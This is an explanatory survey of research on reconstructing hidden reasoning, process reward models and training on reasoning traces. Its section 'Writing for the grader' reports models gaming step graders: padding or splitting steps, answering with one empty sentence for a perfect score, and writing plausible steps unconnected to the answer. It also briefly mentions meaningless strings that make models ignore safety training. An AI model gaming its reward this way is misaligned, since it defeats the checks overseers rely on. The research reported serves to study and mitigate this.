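A thought that raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.8 receives a reward of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) adds reasoning to existing text, then uses reinforcement learning, with another model as the judge, to make the thoughts more useful. None of these rewards depends on what the text's author was thinking.

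### Giving a robot inner speech

Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, apply a similar idea to recorded actions. People in the same situation often act differently, and a cloned policy may fail to reproduce that variety. Their system, MIMIC, assumes that an unseen *inner speech* m comes between seeing and acting:

P(action | situation) = ∫ P(action | situation, m) × P(m | situation) dm

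The integral plays the same role as the sum over thoughts, because the system represents m as a list of numbers.

To create the training data, the researchers show a vision-language model recordings of eight demonstrations at a time. They prompt it to imagine being the agent and to write the thoughts that distinguish each recording from the others. They then convert these written thoughts into numbers and train two networks. One generates inner speech from recent images, and the other chooses actions from the current situation and the inner speech. While acting, the robot generates new inner speech at regular intervals. A designer can also start it off with a written description of a behavior, such as gripping the box from the right.

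In a box-aligning task, ordinary cloning succeeded 66.5% of the time and scored 0.47 for behavioral variety. MIMIC reached 72.3% and 0.61 with settings chosen for variety, while settings chosen for success raised its success rate to 80.2% but its variety score fell to 0.42. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, MIMIC raised the average score with a simulated human partner from 115.8 to 151.8 in one kitchen and from 215.8 to 227.6 in another.

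These gains are weak evidence that the inner speech resembles the demonstrators' thoughts. On the box task, replacing the descriptions with random numbers also beat ordinary cloning, though by a smaller margin, so some of the improvement may come from giving the policy any extra input that varies. The inner speech is also generated by a prompt to describe what distinguishes eight recordings. The thoughts attributed to one demonstrator therefore depend on which seven other recordings are in the group, which could not have affected what the demonstrator was actually thinking.

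Trivedi and colleagues say they take inspiration from theories of inner speech, but they don't claim that their system reproduces human thinking.

### Why the method can prefer a tidier thought

Suppose whoever wrote the squares solution did go through the squares. The calculation still favors algebra by three to one, because both methods make the printed answer equally likely and algebra had the higher prior. A language model's prior comes largely from written solutions, which tend to include neat derivations and leave out the searching that came before them.

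Repeating the procedure doesn't correct this. If the expectation step preserves the ratio of three to one, the maximization step trains the model to reproduce it, and the ratio will be the same after a hundred rounds. Now suppose that people who go through the squares reach 324 only 60% of the time, while people who use algebra still reach it 90% of the time. In a collection of similar problems with only correct solutions, each round would multiply the odds in favor of algebra by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The odds would pass 20 to 1 after five rounds, even if half the authors had gone through the squares.

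Reconstructed thoughts can be untidy. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had a model write the "hidden thoughts" behind mathematical and legal texts. One text states a lemma whose entire proof is "This is immediate from the definitions." In the model's reconstruction, the writer says "Hmm", tries to remember the lemma, recalls the definitions and wonders whether the argument follows. A mathematician who calls a proof immediate may have had none of these doubts.

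In another example, a court explains why it will remove pricing information from a published decision. In the reconstructed reasoning, the judge searches for a justification and has an "Aha!" moment on realizing that competitors could use the information. But according to the opinion, all three parties had already agreed on what to remove, so the judge could have taken the argument from one of them.

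Hesitations and corrections don't show that written reasoning is authentic, because researchers can ask for them. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) prompts a model to imitate a person thinking aloud who occasionally misremembers a fact with confidence and then backtracks. The resulting text would contain the false starts that usually make a spoken report seem genuine.

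### Useful without being true

Defenders of these methods can reply that a reconstruction can be useful even if the demonstrator never reasoned that way. A student who works out why a step in a proof is valid learns some mathematics, even if the mathematician first found the step by trial and error. In the example with the squares, the algebra is also better to learn, because it works just as easily for much larger numbers.

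Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, provide good evidence for this reply. They prompt a model to simulate an expert analyzing a finished document, rather than to recover the author's thoughts, and place the analysis after the document. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one on ordinary documents and the other on documents with analyses. The second model was trained on only about a third as many documents, but scored 50.1% on GSM8K, compared with 19.2% for the first.

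Ishibashi and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Training on legal texts with hidden thoughts raised their model's accuracy on science and mathematics questions from 64.0% to 68.3%, while training on the legal texts alone raised it to 66.2%. The hidden thoughts were about law, so the extra gain probably came from learning general habits, such as recalling relevant facts and checking a conclusion.

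The reply works when the goal is to train a more capable learner, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a particular judge ruled as they did or which faulty rule a pupil is using. Even if the model that wrote a reconstruction gets better test scores, the reconstruction may still be wrong about the judge or the pupil.

### Checking a reconstruction against its author

Researchers need evidence from outside the finished text to find out what its author thought. A draft with 256 and 289 crossed out would suggest that the author went through the squares one by one. So would a long time spent on a new problem with larger numbers. If two consecutive squares differ by 2,001, algebra quickly gives n = 1,000 and an answer of 1,001² = 1,002,001, while someone going through the squares from the beginning would have to check about a thousand.

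In a broader test, researchers could record people thinking aloud as they write solutions, then give a model only the finished text and ask it to reconstruct their thoughts. Each reconstruction should match the writer's own recording better than it matches recordings of other people who solved the same problem. Without that comparison, a high score could mean only that people solving the same problem use similar words. The recordings would have gaps, so a reconstructed step might have occurred even if it is missing from the recording. But a reconstruction that goes straight to the answer is incomplete if the writer spent two minutes on an approach that failed.

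Reconstructed reasoning is easier to compare with the original when the demonstrator is a language model whose written trace is available. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that traces reconstructed from a model's answers only partly matched the wording of the real ones, but still improved the student models trained on them.

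## What process supervision checks when it grades each step

Training on recorded or reconstructed steps requires someone to write them first. Developers can instead let a model write its own steps and then grade what it writes. *Outcome supervision* grades only the final answer, while *process supervision* grades each step.

### Building a grader

People can't grade every step a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict the grades. They build this *process reward model* as follows:

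1. They split each solution into steps, usually at line breaks.
2. They give each step a label y, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. They train a language model to read the problem and the solution so far, and to output a score r between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Training minimizes −Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], which is small when the scores are close to the labels.
4. They combine the step scores into one score for the solution, often by taking the lowest score or multiplying them all.

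An *outcome reward model* works the same way, except that its label depends on whether the final answer is right. Developers use both kinds to pick the best of many solutions or supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

Here is a solution to 38 + 47 with a mistake in step 2. The scores are invented.

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. 8 + 7 = 15 | 0.98 |
| 2. Write 5 and carry 2 | 0.05 |
| 3. 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | 0.40 |
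| 4. The answer is 85 | 0.60 |

Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks because its final answer, 85, is correct. Under process supervision, the lowest step score is 0.05 and the product of the scores is about 0.01, so the solution fails. Multiplying the scores also penalizes longer solutions, since ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60.

Step 3 is hard to label because its sum is correct but ignores the 2 that was supposedly carried. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the label as the position of the first error, because the meaning of "correct" can become ambiguous after that.

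### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K. They trained one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate written solutions, which counts as process supervision because the training target includes every step. They trained another copy only on its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in STaR. Each model then attempted every test problem 96 times and gave its most common answer.

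The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time for the imitator and 23.5% for the other model. For each model, the researchers then had people check the steps in 200 solutions that reached the correct answer. These raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitator's solutions and 19.8% of the other model's. The figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters saw lowers them to 4.8% and 7.9%.

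One of the flawed solutions is about a man who uses six face masks a day. To find how many he uses in two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models. People marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. When the process reward model chose among the imitator's solutions, wrong steps fell from 11.4% to 3.5% and wrong answers from 22.3% to 14.1%. An outcome reward model did nearly as well, with 4.4% and 14.8%. Its scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it had trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to math, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

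There is also a safety argument for process supervision. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to push users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead grade each action on its own merits, the assistant earns no extra reward for changing what users want later. This works only if the graders understand the actions well enough to judge them.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, whose competition problems are harder than those in GSM8K. They collected 800,000 labels from people who rated individual steps good, neutral or bad. Process supervision significantly outperformed outcome supervision, and their best process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. The labels were expensive, and other researchers soon looked for a way to do without them.

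### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had a language model finish each partial solution eight times. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and tried two labels:

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

soft label = continuations that reach the correct answer ÷ all continuations

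Rewarding steps with a grader trained on hard labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. An outcome reward model raised accuracy to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

These labels measure whether a step is useful, not whether it is correct. Suppose that six of eight continuations from the mistaken step "carry 2" overlook the 2 and reach the correct answer, 85. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1, so the mistake passes. A correct opening to a very hard problem gets 0 if the model can't finish the solution. As *SCAN* (2025) points out, a grader trained this way estimates how likely the particular model that wrote the continuations is to reach the right answer. A stronger model would give the same step a different label.

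In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the difference matters. They trained graders on labels from several sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where the grader must find the first error in each solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is high only if the grader does well on both flawed and correct solutions. They also had each grader choose the best of eight solutions to problems from seven other test sets.

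| Source of the step labels | Labeled solutions | Finding errors (F1) | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The grader trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the least data, but the one trained on the new continuation labels was slightly better at choosing answers. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than any of the graders. The reversal still makes sense, because accepting a bad step on the way to a right answer does no harm when only the answer counts.

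Zhang and colleagues responded by keeping only the solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a grader trained on it found errors about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

### Step judgments from answers alone

The newest approach uses no step labels as training data. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called TIPS, in which a model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts about it, labels every step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is right. The model gets a reward of 1 if that final prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels aren't rewarded directly, but reinforcement learning strengthens the whole response, so careful checking becomes more common if it leads to better predictions.

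Training on only 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The grader that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels had scored 56.5, although it used an older model and did not write out its thoughts. Writing out thoughts seems to be essential. For another version of the 4-billion-parameter model, training raised the score by 13.9 points when the model wrote its thoughts first and by 0.7 when it gave only labels.

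Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality:

information about the steps ≥ H(verdict | first look) − H(error) − H(verdict | step labels, first look)

The left side is how much the written thoughts reveal about which steps are correct, beyond what the model picks up on first reading the solution. Each H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict before thinking, the second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone supplied the true step labels. Suppose the first term is 0.9 bits, the second is 0.29 bits because the model's verdicts are wrong 5% of the time, and the third is 0.1 bits. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.51 bits of information about the steps.

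The guarantee weakens when the steps don't determine the outcome. On tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, a failure may come from something the model never did, and TIPS helped less, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the first bad step from 43.7% to 49.1%. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at predicting outcomes, while its step judgments peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues think it found a shortcut for predicting the outcome.

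Solutions like the one with "carry 2" also cause a problem for this method, because a grader that catches the mistake and concludes that 85 must be wrong loses the reward, while a grader that misses the mistake keeps it. Such cases do little harm in training as long as they are rare.

### Valid, useful or actually taken

A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and useful if it tends to lead to the right answer. Whether the solver actually took the step is a separate property. Human labels mostly concern validity, and continuation labels mostly concern usefulness. *VersaPRM* (2025), for example, defines a good step as correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful. A grader can apply all four criteria without knowing how the solver reached the answer.

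Suppose a teacher asks for two whole numbers that add up to 12 and multiply to 35. Ana guesses 5 and 7, sees that they work, and then writes this for the teacher:

1. Call one number x, so the other is 12 − x.
2. Then x(12 − x) = 35, so x² − 12x + 35 = 0.
3. This factors as (x − 5)(x − 7) = 0, so the numbers are 5 and 7.

Ben writes down exactly what he thought:

1. 35 ends in 5, so one of the numbers must be 5.
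2. 12 − 5 = 7, so the numbers are 5 and 7.

| | Valid | Useful | Taken before reaching the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's equation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben's remark about the last digit | No | Yes | Yes |

A careful grader passes Ana and fails Ben, because the product 1 × 35 also ends in 5, though neither factor is 5. Continuation labels would probably pass both, since anyone who starts from "one of the numbers must be 5" will get the right answer. No label depends on the last column. If Ben learns that his honest account loses marks, he can improve his grade by writing Ana's solution while still thinking as he did before.

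Step grades measure *trace validity*, which is whether the steps in a trace are correct by the rules of the problem. That suits a grader whose job is to check proofs. Ana's argument is sound however she found it, and a reader who wants to know whether 5 and 7 are correct should prefer it to Ben's. A high grade becomes misleading when someone treats it as evidence of how the solver thought.

Unlike Ana, a language model writes its steps before its answer and reads them as it continues, so they can influence the answer. Training it to write valid steps could therefore improve the reasoning it uses. But Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent a model's reasoning, most of which takes place inside the network. Finding out whether an answer depends on the steps requires separate tests of faithfulness, such as changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

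### Writing for the grader

A grader is also a model with weaknesses, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school math contest, using step scores as the only reward. With a grader called Skywork, the model's average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its share of correct answers never exceeded 4%.

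The researchers had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded, without changing the mathematics, to see what it had learned. The untrained model averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641, but rewording lowered the trained model's average to 0.472. Style accounted for (0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but the low accuracy suggests that little of it came from better reasoning. Before this training, rewording ordinary solutions had rarely changed a grader's scores by more than 0.1, so a standard check for sensitivity to style would not have revealed the problem.

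A second grading model, from the Qwen family, looked for the first wrong step. The model trained with it eventually answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistakes, so it earned a perfect score, but accuracy fell to zero.

The experiment is a harsh test because such a small model rarely solves AIME problems, which left little correct work to reward, and because it ignored the answers completely, which no developer would have to do. But similar behavior appears elsewhere. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that exploit the averaging of step scores. A solution with one wrong step in four has an average of 0.75. If the model splits each correct step into three, nine of its ten steps are correct and the average rises to 0.90, though the mistake remains. Under another scoring rule, models put their whole solution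 into a single step, which earned full marks if the grader accepted it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several reports of models doing both without improving their answers.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models writing "convincing but disconnected" steps, which look sound to the grader but play no part in producing the answer. These steps are harder to spot than padding or empty sentences. A grader that judged validity better would not help much, because the steps may all be valid.

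### Letting the answer overrule the steps

Early remedies limited how much a model could gain from step scores. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models produced nonsense or needless steps, and reduced the problem by capping the rewards and bounding their total. Most newer remedies give the final answer more weight. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a problem whose answer is 117. A response earns 1.0 for answering 117 and 0.6 for answering 118, a known near miss. Any other response is scored on its steps. A response loses 0.3 if it repeats steps without reaching 117, because models had learned to repeat early steps that earned partial credit.

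*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when the answers give the model nothing to learn from. In the training method it builds on, a model tries each problem several times, and the reward for each attempt depends on how it compares with the others. If every attempt fails, the comparison is useless because all the attempts are equally bad. This happens often on hard problems. For example, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

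VeriGate doesn't use the step scores if some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. If all attempts fail, it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. It then subtracts the average credit for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. A trick that raises every credit by the same amount therefore has no effect on the result.

The researchers report average relative gains of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In absolute terms, mean accuracy over six tests rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger.

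| Reward | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.8% |
| Answers only, with a corrected training formula | 26.6% |
| Step scores only, multiplied together | 10.0% |
| The same step scores, used only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Using step scores alone seriously hurt performance, and using them only for the hopeless cases fixed the problem. VeriGate beats the better answers-only method by just 1.2 points, and more than two thirds of its 3-point gain over the basic method comes from a single set of contest problems.

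Agrawal and colleagues also scored the trained models' solutions with an outside grader not used in training. The model trained on multiplied step scores averaged 0.51 from the grader used in its training but only 0.03 from the outside one, which suggests that it had learned to produce what its training grader scores highly. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The researchers take this as a sign of better reasoning, although both models' answers earned almost the same tiny average reward for correctness (0.017 and 0.016).

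Giving the answer priority means rewarding wrong steps when the answer is right, which process supervision was supposed to prevent. If one attempt at 38 + 47 contains the mistaken step "carry 2" but reaches 85, while another reaches 75, VeriGate rewards the first attempt in full, including the mistake. Tiwari and colleagues recommend checking both the steps and the answer, and training a model against a grader to test it before relying on it.

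Another option is to replace the learned grader with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step against a declared rule for the kind of input and output the step may have. Flattering prose has no effect on this check, but the check covers only what the rule specifies. A rule that "carry" must produce a whole number would accept an incorrect 2, but a program that redid the addition would reject it. Both programs would accept Ana's equation, because every line of it is true.

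## What models learn from imitating reasoning traces

A language model trained on reasoning traces usually gives better answers than one trained on answers alone. It may learn the procedure in the traces, so that after seeing many worked column additions it can use the method on new sums. Or it may learn only the format, meaning how people lay out digits and carries. The extra computation may also help. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing fifty tokens before the answer lets it do more calculation, whatever those tokens are.

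Researchers can test these explanations by training a model on traces paired with the wrong problems. This preserves the traces' format and length but removes their connection to the problem. The model's answers should get much worse if it needs the procedure, but hardly change if it needs only the format or the extra tokens before the answer.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran this test on mazes. Their demonstrator was a program that uses *A\* search* (pronounced "A-star"), which keeps a list of cells it could explore next and gives each one a score:

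score = steps from the start + steps to the goal if there were no walls

The search always explores the cell with the lowest score. Suppose the start is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (3, 1). The cell at (2, 1) is one step from each, so it scores 2. The cell at (1, 2) is one step from the start and three from the goal, so it scores 4, and the search explores (2, 1) first.

The trace has a "create" line for each cell the program adds to its list and a "close" line for each cell it explores. The plan, which is the path from start to goal, follows the trace. The researchers wrote a checker that replays each trace and rejects it if even one line enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just explored, or explores a cell that isn't on the list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different path from the plan.

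The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 loop-free mazes, each 30 cells by 30. All the models saw the same mazes and correct plans. One model trained without traces, one with the true traces, and one with traces shuffled among the mazes. The table shows how often each model found a correct path on these mazes and on four unfamiliar types.

| Training data | Training type | Another type without loops | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
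|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| True traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

The model trained on swapped traces did about as well as the one trained on true traces, but it never wrote a valid trace. Its traces typically started from the wrong cell or went through walls, because they described a search of some other maze. It then wrote a correct plan for the maze it had been given.

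A second set of models, trained on mazes with random walls, showed a larger difference between true and swapped traces. On that type of maze, models trained on true traces produced correct plans 56.2% of the time, compared with 89.1% for models trained on swapped traces. On caves, the figures were 62.1% and 95.4%. The models trained on swapped traces also did better when the researchers repeated the training from a different random starting point.

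In another experiment, the researchers swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. The researchers suggest that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. The dip also hints that a model with true traces uses their content, since a few irrelevant traces would probably do no harm if the model ignored the content completely.

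### Longer problems and reinforcement learning

On familiar mazes, the model trained on true traces looks as if it has learned A\* search. When its plan was correct, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. To see whether this held for other trace lengths, Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 mazes whose true traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes with shorter and longer traces.

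| Length of the true trace | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 tokens (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A longer trace has more lines that could be wrong, so some decline is expected. The middle of the training range is 2,250 tokens, and the middle of the longest group is 4,250. If the error rate per line were the same at both lengths, validity would fall from 0.879 to roughly 0.879^(4,250 ÷ 2,250) ≈ 0.78. The actual figure is much lower, at 0.52, so the model also makes more mistakes per line when a problem is longer than those it trained on.

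A model that imitates reasoning traces can fail on easy problems too. Researchers took a model trained on mazes and tested it on 100 grids with no walls around the start or the goal. A\* search would go almost straight to the goal, but the model solved only five of the grids and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

Next, the researchers applied reinforcement learning with rewards based only on the plan. The model trained on random walls with true traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% correct plans on that type of maze, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the mazes without loops, validity stayed close to 98% while accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%. The model with swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% on the same mazes and still produced no valid traces.

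### The case against reading traces as reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build a general argument on these results. Developers usually reward a model for correct answers, and such training doesn't require the text before the answer to mean to the model what it means to a reader. The text only has to make a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer | problem + trace) > P(correct answer | problem)

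Many strings could satisfy this inequality, including unreadable ones. Researchers have found that adding certain meaningless strings to a prompt can make a model ignore its safety training. On this view, a model writes "hmm" and "aha" because people often write them in its training text. Its steps may happen to make sense, but readers can't rely on that, and further training on answers could make the steps less readable without making the answers worse.

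Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a companion experiment outside mazes, in which researchers fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions. Models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than models trained on correct traces with the same answers. In a related study, models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the most accurate, but people found those traces the hardest to interpret. Another study found that showing people a trace made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend checking the answer instead of trusting the steps.

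The main maze experiments used small models trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on traces written in English, and found a different pattern.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Training type | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Answers only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| True traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
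| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The researchers consider these results largely consistent with the others, because training on swapped traces greatly improved the original model. But the swapped traces added nothing, since training on answers alone worked slightly better on the first two types of maze in the table and much better in caves. True traces gave a clear advantage on mazes with long corridors, though not in caves, so the content of the traces sometimes mattered a great deal for this model.

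The checker also treats a trace with one misplaced line among hundreds the same as a trace of another maze, even though the first may contain nearly everything needed to find the path. A low validity score therefore doesn't mean a trace is useless or unrelated to the problem.

Finally, the two small models may reach their plans in different ways, like the two people who add 38 and 47. The success of training on swapped traces shows that a model can solve these mazes without a relevant trace, but a model trained on true traces may still use its traces. Its 97.7% validity on familiar mazes would be hard to achieve by copying only the general look of a search.

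### Problems that need the right steps

A follow-up from some of the same researchers strengthens the case for content. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on computer-generated word problems with up to 15 operations. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee, then asks for the number of organs in the marsh. A program can check every line against the quantities that step should use.

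| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Tokens shuffled in 10% of sentences | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Tokens shuffled in 30% of sentences | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The first column makes swapped traces look nearly as good as they did in the mazes, but most of those problems were short. The model solved almost every problem with four operations or fewer and only 30% of those with eleven. On the longest problems it did little better than a program that always answers 0, which would score about 15%. (The answers are remainders after division by 23, and 0 is the most common.)

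Swapped traces may have worked better in mazes because the answer is a whole path, which a model can work out one move at a time as it writes, even after an irrelevant trace. The answer to each word problem is a single number, so the model has to do the intermediate work before it answers. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

The model trained on lightly shuffled traces did as well as the one trained on true traces, even though none of its own traces passed the check. A failed check therefore doesn't always indicate worse performance. The model could apparently recover what it needed from slightly shuffled text. With more shuffling, accuracy on long problems fell sharply.

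Even the model with true traces wrote invalid traces for 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems. More than half of those invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, an error a reader could easily miss.

A model trained on true traces usually calculates only the quantities it needs, which earlier researchers took as a sign that it plans ahead. But when Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the model still included calculations that only the original question required. When they trained a model on traces with unnecessary steps, it wrote unnecessary steps too. Some of the apparent planning may therefore be copied from the training data.

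### How much of a trace a model needs

If the content of a trace matters, removing parts of it should have an effect. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports such a test on models that carry out tasks on websites. Learners trained on a stronger model's actions and full reasoning succeeded at 41.5% of tasks, compared with 33.6% for those trained on the actions alone. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters lowered success to 31.0%, and cutting it off after 250 lowered success to 26.8%. Truncated reasoning may have led to worse results than no reasoning because the learners copied the habit of stopping in the middle of a thought.

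However, removing the middle of a trace can be harmless. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) kept the beginnings and ends of long traces and dropped about 20% of the tokens in between. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score on three tests rose from 65.8% to 67.5%. Keeping only the beginnings gave 62.2%, and keeping only the ends gave 59.9%. The middle sections often contained repeated checks and abandoned attempts, so a model can learn to solve the problems without seeing every step the demonstrator wrote. But those sections are also some of the most useful evidence of how the demonstrator searched for a solution.

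In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) varied the quality of the traces. They had a strong model answer reading-comprehension questions, trained a smaller model on its reasoning and answers, and tested the smaller model on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. On the questions about religion, the smaller model scored 87.3% after training on traces with correct answers and 72.4% after training on all the traces. When trained only on traces with wrong answers, it scored 13.4%, well below its score before this training.

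This is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because the last model trained on the wrong answers as well as the reasoning that led to them. It may have learned to answer badly from the answers alone. Valmeekam and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing swapped traces with correct plans. A similar fairness experiment would keep the flawed reasoning but replace each wrong answer with the right one.

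### Reading another model's trace

A trace can also help a model that reads it without training on it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided traces from stronger models into ten parts and showed weaker models progressively more of each trace. The weaker models then tried to solve the same problem, either by answering at once or by continuing the reasoning first. Their accuracy generally rose as they saw more of the trace, and with all of it they nearly matched the stronger models.

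Some of this help was just copying. On AIME, the high-school math contest, models that had to answer immediately usually got a problem right only once the answer had appeared in the trace. This was true in 94.5% of the cases where a model eventually got the problem right.

When the models could continue the reasoning, 88.1% of the first successes came before the trace gave the answer. Some of those models could have solved the problem without help, and each had several chances to succeed by luck. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately examined 494 cases in which the model had failed without any of the trace and succeeded before the answer appeared. In about half, the useful part of the trace was a general approach, such as a way to set up an equation. In nearly all the others, it was a partial result. Another language model classified the cases, and its labels matched the researchers'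 on 42 of the 50 they checked.

These traces contained information about the problem that another model could use. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that models can also gain from traces from older models and other developers' models. But a trace, like Ana's equation for finding 5 and 7, can help a reader even if it doesn't describe how its author reached the answer.

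### Human solutions and model solutions

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared correct solutions written by people, which developers often treat as the best training data, with solutions written by a language model, including some that ended in the wrong answer. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small model that learned from a larger one in the same family. MATH and GSM8K are the math tests from earlier sections, and MBPP consists of short programming tasks.

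| Training traces | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Human-written, paraphrased by a model | 20% | Not reported | 28% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Model-written, correct answers | 23% | 38% | 29% |

Models trained on traces with wrong answers outscored models trained on correct human solutions on all three tests. The difference on MATH is only about ten problems out of 500, and the researchers reported each model's best score during training, which makes small differences less reliable. The 11-point difference on GSM8K is stronger evidence. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, also did better on GSM8K with wrong-answer traces, scoring 59%, compared with 39% with human solutions.

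A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the larger model's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. They also found that four of ten traces with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if English and at least one math course are required. The model counted the same three combinations three times and missed the other six, but its total of 9 was still correct.

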